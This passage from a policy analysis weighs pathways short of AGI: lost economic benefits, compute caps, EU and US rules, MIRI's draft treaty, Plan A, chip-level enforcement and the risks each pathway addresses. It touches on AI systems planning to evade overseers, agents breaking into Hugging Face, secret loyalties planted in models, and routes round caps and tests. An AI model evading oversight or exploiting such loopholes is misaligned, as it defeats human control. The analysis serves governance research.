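If that is right, the largest economic gains would come from AI that does ordinary jobs, and to do most of a job, AI needs to be general and work without much supervision. Epoch AI adds that AI is unlikely to automate science first, because scientists do more than reason. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Some of the others involve handling tissue samples or toxic materials.

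The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, because companies buy more equipment partly in response to new inventions. In the standard model of economic growth, with labour accounting for 0.6 of output (the figure Epoch AI uses), each point of technical progress eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points, to the growth of labour productivity. This would raise research's share to about 35%, which is still a minority. A more basic problem is that output is a poor measure of what people want from science. A cheap pill that prevented cancer might even lower measured output for a while, since hospitals would have less to do.

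Relins and Birks explain why generality matters so much for ordinary work. A narrow system needs labelled data and specialists to build it, whereas putting a general model to a new use takes about as much work as writing a prompt. They regard this ease as a danger as well as an attraction. Suppose an office has 200 small tasks, each worth $20,000 a year to automate. Nobody will spend $500,000 on a narrow tool for any one of them, but together they are worth $4 million a year. A ban on general models would give up nearly all of that. A rule that kept general models passive would give up less, and how much less would depend on how long people took to check and use the output.

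Other economists want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is the best known. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of work that AI would affect, 4.6%, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. He thought larger gains were possible if companies built AI to give people such as nurses, teachers and electricians reliable information when they need it, which is almost exactly what Karnofsky means by a tool.

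Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of work looks far too low now that agents can complete software tasks that would take a person a week. But even if AI affected 40% of all work and the savings per task stayed the same, his formula would give a productivity gain of only 5.8%. The formula counts savings on existing work and leaves out new science, so it captures little of what people most hope for from AGI.

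Models at the other extreme assume that machines can do every task. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many of these predict growth of 20% a year or more. At 20%, the economy would be about six times larger after a decade. The gap between 5.8% and sixfold is mostly due to the same arithmetic that limits a research project. As long as some essential tasks need people, those tasks limit overall growth. If none do, machines can produce more machines, and growth becomes self-reinforcing. "Every task" includes plumbing and childcare as well as office work, and the models don't establish that machines will soon be able to do all of it.

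Current growth figures are little help in choosing between these estimates. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a report that official statistics have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. This is because they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, rather than productivity gains in offices. Companies have been selling capable agents for only a year or two, so it is too early to tell from such figures how much benefit would be lost under a rule against autonomy.

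### What people could have without AGI

Aguirre's claim holds up fairly well for science but badly for economic growth. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and its middle rows are the least certain.

| Benefit | Without AGI | What would be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structures and weather forecasts | Available now from narrow models | Almost nothing |
| Proofs, and software that people can check automatically | Available from general models, with experts directing them | Speed, and results that need millions of steps nobody supervises |
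| New medicines and materials | Available, but somewhat later | Some laboratory time; trials would take about as long |
| Cheaper office work | Partly available | Much of the saving on jobs where checking takes as long as doing |
| Growth of 20% a year or more | Probably not available | Nearly all of it, since people would remain the bottleneck |

The second row raises a difficulty for Aguirre. The general models that experts direct in mathematics also run in swarms, and he would restrict them heavily because they are strong in all three properties. People would keep far more of the benefit if "without AGI" means keeping today's agents and going no further than if it means going back to passive models. They would also pay less for it each year. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, an effort like the one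 on Navier–Stokes would cost about $16,000 in two years, but some of the fall comes from training new models, which a strict ban would prevent.

A cure for ageing is the hardest benefit to classify as needing general, autonomous AI or not, and it matters because it would save most of the lives counted in Bostrom's case for an early launch. Whoever or whatever invented a treatment meant to add 20 years to human life, doctors would have to follow people for decades to confirm that it worked. They could move faster if they had a reliable early sign, such as a blood test that predicted how long a patient would live. Finding one is a prediction problem, but it would need data from people followed over many years, and much of that data doesn't exist yet. An AGI might find a way around this that nobody has thought of. If it didn't, it would save fewer lives in its first decades than Bostrom's models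 assume, so fewer people would die because the world had relied on tools in the meantime.

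## Can the limits be defined, verified and enforced?

A country that chose to give up some of AI's benefits would still have to define its limits on AI in terms that inspectors could check. People mainly want to limit what AI systems can do, but counting computer chips is much easier than measuring capabilities.

### What a rule could measure

The proposals draw their lines in six main places.

| What the rule limits | How outsiders could check | How someone could get round it |
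| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used for training | Count chips, hours and electricity, even before training starts | Find better algorithms, or let a small model think for longer |
| Computation used for running | Meter the chips all the time | Split the work between data centres or companies |
| Capability | Test the finished model | Improve the scaffold after the test, or avoid looking for dangerous abilities |
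| Autonomy | Inspect each product and its permissions | Put the model in a loop |
| Domain | Read the training data and test for other skills | Define the domain broadly |
| Automated AI research | Read company records and interview staff | Call it ordinary software work |

Most proposals start with training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. NVIDIA's H100 chip, the usual reference point, performs about 10¹⁵ of them per second, so 10,000 H100s would take a little over a day to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

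Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model exists. Developers can, however, estimate beforehand how much computation a training run will need. The chips are also expensive and come from very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of those used for AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers can't do without it.

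Compute is a rough measure of risk. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Autonomy is closer to what people fear but much harder to regulate, since a few lines of code can turn a passive model into an agent. Automated AI research may be the most important thing to limit, but even METR's investigators, whom Anthropic gave internal access, could publish only part of what they saw.

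### Europe's two lines

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already relies on compute. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since companies could dispute that wording, the European Commission added an indicator in 2025. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much compute its training used.

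The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

This is a sensible way to use a rough measure, because crossing the threshold triggers closer scrutiny and regulators can correct the result when a model is wrongly included or left out. But it would not keep AI within any of the intermediate paths. Aguirre complains that the Act doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military AI, and can restrict only what companies deploy in Europe, not what they develop elsewhere.

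### The American bills of late 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several have been drafted. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By early December there were three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

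| Proposal | Main limit | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models would need approval before release | Approval comes after training |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

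The SAFE AI Act comes closest to staged development. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of the law would not apply for 18 months. If the length of the tasks agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, and agents that now finish a week's work will finish about 32 weeks' work.

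A limit on how fast capabilities grow may be easier to measure than a limit on their level, because measurements that are all too high by the same factor still give the right growth rate. But developers could train for the regulator's tests, or hold back results until the next measuring period.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A harm threshold at least addresses the right thing, but nobody can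 measure the harm from an unreleased model. To block one, the regulator would have to win an argument about a forecast against the company that knows the model best.

### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre would ban any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report their computation once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in use. His risk tiers would apply to models below the caps.

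Aguirre's accounting rules close a loophole. If a company used a huge model's answers to train a small one with little compute, he would count the huge model's training towards the small one's total, because it affected the result. Fine-tuned models would similarly inherit the total of the model they started from. But he doesn't count discarded trial models, so a company could train many candidates just below the cap and keep the best.

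The running cap is meant to stop a superintelligence from thinking extremely fast, and it would leave a lot of room for today's swarms of AI agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 410,000 per second. If each token took two trillion operations (a guess, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figure), the writing used about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, less than 1% of the cap. To reach the cap, the agents would have had to read more than a hundred times as much as they wrote.

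The strict liability that Aguirre wants for systems strong in all three properties would also be "joint and several": a victim could recover the full damages from any company responsible for the system, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could go to prison in the worst cases. Courts could order a company to stop a dangerous training run. A developer could avoid the strict regime by showing that its computation was at least ten times below the caps, which takes much less argument than showing that a model is "passive".

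### Chips that enforce the rules

Much of the enforcement would happen inside the AI chips. Aguirre proposes giving them features similar to those that already prevent modern phones from running unapproved operating systems.

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message. If the answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.
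- It could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could stop after a fixed amount of work unless a "governor" signed a new licence. Regulators could then switch a model off by not renewing the licence.
- It could produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computation used to train a model.

Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version, but Scher and colleagues expect these chips to have security holes that their owners could exploit. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a competent government, and want inspectors on site until then.

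Engineers are working on the tools those inspectors would need. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which taps the network of a rack of NVIDIA chips and reruns some of the work to check that the owner declared it honestly. One rack is a useful start, but a treaty would need this method to work in buildings with hundreds of thousands of chips, whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

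### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits than Aguirre, because they think setting the line too high could be fatal.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | Aguirre | MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | No rule | No rule | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | Sign of a general-purpose model | No rule | Ban on further training of existing models above this amount |
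| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new rule | No rule | Ban on new models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Reporting | Banned |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | No new rule | Ban | Banned |

The ban on new models would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval after seeing all the code and data, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list.

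Countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists own that many. Sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to start on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day for those above 1,000 and by the hundredth for those above 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty's text allows only 120 days. The delay matters because 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level in 12 days. One such run wouldn't produce a superintelligence with current methods, so the low cap leaves inspectors some room for error.

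Inspectors must also tell training from ordinary use. Chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow connections between chips would prevent large training runs but still allow a chatbot to run. Reinforcement learning already blurs this difference, because much of its computation is spent running the model as it attempts tasks. If inspectors couldn't be sure how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

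A more serious problem is that the treaty was designed for the AI of 2025. Scher and colleagues focused on training because running existing models didn't seem to do much to advance AI research. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to police its use as well, with more invasive checks. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has reached that point or is close to it.

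### How Plan A would find the chips

Plan A would allow much larger training runs than MIRI's treaty, so it depends even more on knowing where the chips are. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would next trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, then move nearly all of them to licensed sites that each country's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. The equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox. On a $10 billion site, that is $10–100 million.

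The plan projects that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. This may be optimistic, because sales records are least useful for finding smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The authors assume that a secret Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents. They think it would need more than a decade to become dangerous because its share of the world's chips would keep shrinking. By the start of 2029, the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of them would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project would have. The project couldn't easily buy more, and AI chips usually last only a few years. It would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

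Better algorithms could still make up for a 200-fold shortage of computing power. This would take ten years if the project's algorithms became about 1.7 times more efficient each year, but the recent rate has been three times or more.

That is plausible for a small team working alone, but under Plan A a secret project could also read everyone else's published work. The plan recommends that companies publish all their AI research so that outsiders can judge whether it is safe. It is meant to limit the damage by getting most progress from larger training runs instead of new algorithms. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with three alternatives: publishing a filtered version, keeping algorithms secret, and banning research that needs a lot of computation. Only the ban would leave a secret project with nothing new to copy or steal. *Additional research for plan a* acknowledges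 "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that team members had different intuitions.

### How a fixed cap wears away

A cap limits computation, but better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. After n years, a fixed amount of computation is therefore worth 3.5ⁿ times as much as at the start:

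after three years, 3.5³ ≈ 43

after five years, 3.5⁵ ≈ 525

| Fixed cap | What it is worth after three years | What it is worth after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |

After five years, MIRI's cap would permit a model as capable as one that today takes 50 times the training compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To hold capability at its original level, regulators would have to lower the cap to 2.3 × 10²² FLOP after three years and 1.9 × 10²¹ after five, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would at first need two years to train a model at the banned level, but after five years they would need less than a day and a half.

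The cost falls even faster. At about $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $560,000. If chip prices also fall by a factor of 1.5 each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, training an equally capable model would cost about $140 in five years. Almost anyone could afford that, so regulators would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

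These figures depend heavily on the annual rate. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, which compounds to 27 after three years and 243 after five. Aguirre cites 2.5 for image recognition, which compounds to about 16 and 98 over the same periods. Even at the slowest of these rates, a cap that nobody adjusts loses most of its effect within a few years.

Aguirre and MIRI both know this. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps, and thinks they might eventually have to be replaced by rules based on risk or capability. MIRI's treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods. This ban is the treaty's most controversial part, and the part that addresses the problem. MIRI thinks it can be enforced because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. This approach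 would be harder to apply to AI agents that can do the same research.

### How much time a compute slowdown buys

A limit on computation could also slow the algorithms, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues built this into a model. The length of task an AI can finish, Y, depends on training compute C and the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y is proportional to (A × C)^0.454

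In the long run, the growth rate of A is proportional to the growth rate of the computation used for experiments. If computation grows half as fast, the logarithm of Y also grows half as fast, so Y takes twice as long to double. The team checked the link between computation and task length on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms at several sizes. The data fitted fairly well, though two families is a small sample.

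The team then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The forecast's dates are already too late, because it assumed that the length of tasks AI agents can complete would double every seven months, and it has recently doubled about twice as fast. The best agents now manage a week's work, so a month's work is only about two doublings away. The relation between computation and progress is more useful than the dates, though it describes a commercial slowdown and not a legal cap.

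The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a fixed cap on training. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, Y would grow by a factor of 43^0.454, or about 5.5, in three years, and by about 17 in five. At the present pace, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. So a cap could slow progress greatly even as better algorithms made it less effective.

How long the cap stays effective depends on what else the law limits. Aguirre's cap applies to each model, so a company could still buy more chips and run thousands of small experiments, and its algorithms might improve as fast as ever. A freeze on all research computation would slow algorithmic progress, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model the rate of that progress would gradually decline.

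But the model assumes that computation limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out runaway progress from AI systems improving AI on the same chips. When the team added human researchers, halving the growth of computation still cut progress by about 45%. They didn't model AI agents that do the research, which are probably the main reason progress at Anthropic has sped up. If agents can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones, a compute cap will delay progress less than the model suggests.

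### A sudden cheap algorithm

Steady erosion of the limits gives regulators some warning, but a breakthrough might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. An entirely different kind of AI might need very little computation, and they concede that the agreement they propose would not withstand that.

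Their treaty would let its technical director change the thresholds immediately, but the United States and China would both have to agree for a change to last beyond 30 days. Supporters of Plan A reply that most big improvements in algorithms depend on large-scale experiments, so an isolated group would struggle to find one. That has mostly been true of deep learning, but it gives little assurance about a method nobody has thought of. Companies racing without a cap run the same risk, though, with many more people looking for such a method.

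### Models that people have already downloaded

A treaty cannot recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers. MIRI therefore proposes letting people use such models but banning further training above 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody can improve them much.

The treaty's monitoring of training runs would do little to stop misuse. Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens to restore dangerous knowledge, which would have taken about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/800 of the smallest run the treaty would monitor. The same attack on a trillion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is still below the monitoring threshold. Turning a downloaded model into an agent requires no training.

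So the rules have to apply before release. Aguirre would give open models no exemption from safety rules, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. These measures would protect people only from future models, and each year of delay adds stronger models to those already released, which nobody can recall.

### Countries that cheat or refuse to join

A secret project needs buildings, electricity and staff, any of which can reveal it. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as large data centres, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Countries that joined an agreement could keep using and buying chips, while those that stayed out would face export controls, then sanctions, and eventually perhaps sabotage or force.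 Gathering the chips in known places also helps with enforcement, because it makes them easier to disable.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing that don't require anyone's permission. This monitoring would be useful even without a treaty, and it would make a treaty easier to accept because the US government wouldn't have to trust another country's declarations.

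Arms control offers some encouragement. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of warships, and inspectors now monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That record is good enough for a treaty meant to keep the number of nuclear powers small, but MIRI's proposed treaty would have to work every time if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

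Compute checks also miss some military uses, such as AI that runs on a drone's own small chip. No army wants foreign inspectors to read its software, and in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI on mobile devices such as weapons.

The more immediate obstacle is that neither government has agreed to any of this. Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, happening at 5–20%.

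### Narrow exemptions as cover

Every proposal allows some narrow systems, so companies would have good reason to describe their models as narrow. MIRI's proposed treaty allows research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Its technical body could also permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. AlphaFold used far too little compute to need that permission, but ESM3, a protein model from 2024, used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

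Suppose a company asks to train a "drug discovery" model with 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to train it on textbooks, computer code and most of the scientific literature, because chemists use all of these. The result would probably be a general model that is especially good at chemistry. Inspectors who read only the application might approve it.

They would have more than the application, however. Under the treaty they could examine the training data and code, take copies of the model during training and stop the run if it developed worrying abilities. A rule could also require an exempt model to fail tests outside its field. A model trained on protein sequences can't write a contract, and it would be hard for a developer to hide training data that would teach it to. Systems that need broad knowledge to do one job are the difficult cases, and self-driving cars may become one of them.

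A model that passes such checks is narrow but could still be harmful. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. An exemption for medical models would therefore also need to test what the model could help someone make.

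## Which risks each pathway lowers, leaves or raises

Even if every developer obeyed the rules, each pathway would address only some of the dangers of AI. The fair comparison for each is with the current race towards AGI.

### Loss of control

The usual argument that people could lose control of AI has four premises: an AI system develops goals that nobody intended, it can plan far enough ahead to evade its overseers, it is good at enough things to succeed, and AI improves too quickly for people to find the problem in time. The argument needs all four, so a pathway can defeat it by almost completely removing just one of them.

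If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of disaster is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A design that cut one of these chances to 10% would lower the total to about 5%. Two designs that each halved a different one would together lower it only to about 10%.

| Pathway | Premise it attacks | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI | Broad ability | Fast progress, if the narrow field is AI research itself |
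| General tools under human direction | Planning and acting without people | Broad ability, and any goals that training produced |
| Predictors without goals | Goals | Broad ability and fast progress |
| Specialised services | Long-range planning by any one system | Broad ability and planning across the network; fast progress |
| Bounded general systems | Planning learned from reward, or extreme optimisation | Goals picked up from human text; fast progress |
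| Staged development | Fast progress | Goals, planning and broad ability |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had broad ability and worked through many steps towards a result. A weather model is too narrow to have done this. But a system that only did machine-learning research would also be narrow, and it could speed up the development of other AI systems. Drexler's services would do the same without any self-improving agent. People could then have less and less time to find faults in new systems, even if every system in use so far had been safe.

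Staged development addresses this directly, but slowing down does not obviously make it safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A pause prevents new steps, but the first danger keeps building because existing models stay in use. Slowing or pausing helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer.

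Gan gives an example based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed race to superhuman AI carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. The last model in the race would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 of the 30 months available if all computing power went to safety. No policy could meet both of the regulator's aims if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

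Supporters of staged development don't claim that it would remove the danger. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A.

### Misuse

Someone who wants to do harm already has a goal, so an AI system without goals of its own can be just as useful to them. As Keep The Future Human points out, a criminal who needs a team of chemists today has to find them, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A capable tool could supply the skill without persuasion.

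Biological design tools show that narrowness offers little protection. These models learn from biological data such as gene and protein sequences and already help researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

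Researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. That works out at 13 tools, eight of which anyone can download and change. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11.

These figures describe what people might do with the tools, not actual harm. A person with a design would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill. General assistants may matter more to people who lack that skill. The safety report says studies suggest that AI can give substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. A general agent that could also operate specialised tools would combine the two dangers, and *BioTIER* (2026) mentions a benchmark that tests how well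 language models use protein design tools. Keeping AI strictly narrow would prevent that combination, but Aguirre's version of tool AI might not, because it allows some general assistants.

Most of the intermediate proposals are poorly suited to preventing this kind of misuse because they limit autonomy, generality or compute. An index from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND rates biological tools by their capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity, not by their autonomy or generality. Compute caps would also miss most of these tools. AlphaFold, for example, needed only a tiny fraction of the computation used for GPT-4.

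Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is the most direct answer among the pathways, though it suits general models better than tools built for biology. Bengio's guardrail can block a harmful answer, but whoever runs the system can remove the guardrail. For biological tools, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, discusses voluntary guidelines, helping society cope with wide access, and letting only researchers with relevant expertise use the riskiest tools. Google DeepMind already restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo in this last way. Restricting access seems justified for the 13 tools above, but it wouldn't affect the copies of the eight open ones that people already have.

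### Concentration of power

A coup usually needs many helpers, and some may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with machines. They describe three dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

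If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces 950 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, when in fact soldiers often desert or stay loyal as a group, but a plot with fewer helpers is still harder to stop.

An AI that does whatever its owner orders would also obey illegal orders, which is a problem for people who want AI to be an obedient tool. An AI that refused to help overthrow a government could replace some of the resistance lost when machines take over the jobs of people who might have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set rules against helping with coups, that auditors search for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems.

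Refusal by AI is a weaker check than refusal by people. Thousands of copies of one model will probably all refuse or all obey, and an owner who controls the weights can retrain the model. Refusal also requires the model to judge its orders, which some supporters of tool AI would rather avoid. But a model can decline to act without resisting correction or shutdown, so developers can allow refusal while still forbidding that resistance.

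Tools have one advantage here, because they need operators, who can refuse. If tools reduced the number of helpers in the example from 1,000 to 200, the chance that nobody refused would be about 13%, which is far higher than 1 in 23,000 but much lower than 60%. So tools make a coup easier than it is today, but probably harder than equally obedient autonomous agents would.

Keep The Future Human acknowledges that power could still concentrate without AGI. It cautions against releasing model weights as a remedy, because users can strip out the safeguards. It favours publicly owned AI, and assistants legally required to put their users' interests above the provider's. Such assistants would protect customers from manipulation, but they wouldn't stop a president who controlled the army's AI from seizing power.

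Enforcing limits would create new powers, because whoever controlled the licences for AI chips could switch off a competitor's or critic's data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each, so ordinary phones and laptops would be unaffected. That is a good answer until better algorithms make dangerous training possible on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues hope that a ban on some AI research would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field.

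Plan A would counter some of these powers by having companies publish how they train their models, which would make it harder to hide a loyalty in one. Firms in several countries would also reach similar levels of ability. Publishing a training method doesn't prove that an army uses a model trained that way, so inspectors would have to check that separately.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without any AI system disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A government funded by workers' taxes has a strong reason to keep workers productive and willing to cooperate. It would have much less reason to do so if its revenue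 came from taxes on AI companies. Some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens for a similar reason.

These losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could lobby for laws that let them replace more. If the state then supported the unemployed, they would become more dependent on a state that had less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but have little say in what happens, and a worse one, in which they can't compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials and struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

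Making individual systems safer does little to prevent job losses, since a predictor without goals or an agent that never schemes can still take over someone's work. Tools that need human operators are more promising because employers must still hire and pay people, though perhaps fewer of them. If a tool makes each worker five times as productive and customers buy three times as much, the employer needs only 60% of its workers. Aguirre expects huge job losses over a period of years even without AGI.

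People can also lose their influence while keeping their jobs. For example, the Claude Code users who approved nearly every permission request were still formally in charge. Grey and Segerie describe a related risk, "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and advisory tools could cause that too.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit gives up, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind one that doesn't. Their argument is convincing for limits that only one country adopts. A rule that binds all competitors can last much longer, as the two-pilot rule has. That rule also gives pilots real bargaining power because planes can't legally fly without them, though they can lose that power whenever the state changes the law. Tools that need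 people would therefore slow gradual disempowerment without removing the competitive pressure behind it.

The extra time could still help if people used it to strengthen their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

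*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A lasting ceiling on AI would break that assumption if it came early enough, but Plan A's long pause would come late. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest depend on a dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035. That would solve poverty but create the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Plan A's supporters hope that trustworthy AI advisers would help voters keep control of the government, but it's unclear why a government that no longer needed voters would keep listening to them.

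### War and racing

A limit reassures a rival only if the rival can verify it. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily confirm that a model has no goals or that its training never rewarded long-range planning. A foreign government might see Bengio's predictor or a well-bounded agent as just another powerful AI project, and might race to match it or try to sabotage it. A truly narrow medical model is less threatening, but narrow military systems could still start an arms race. A country that gave up agents would also have to worry about rivals that kept them.

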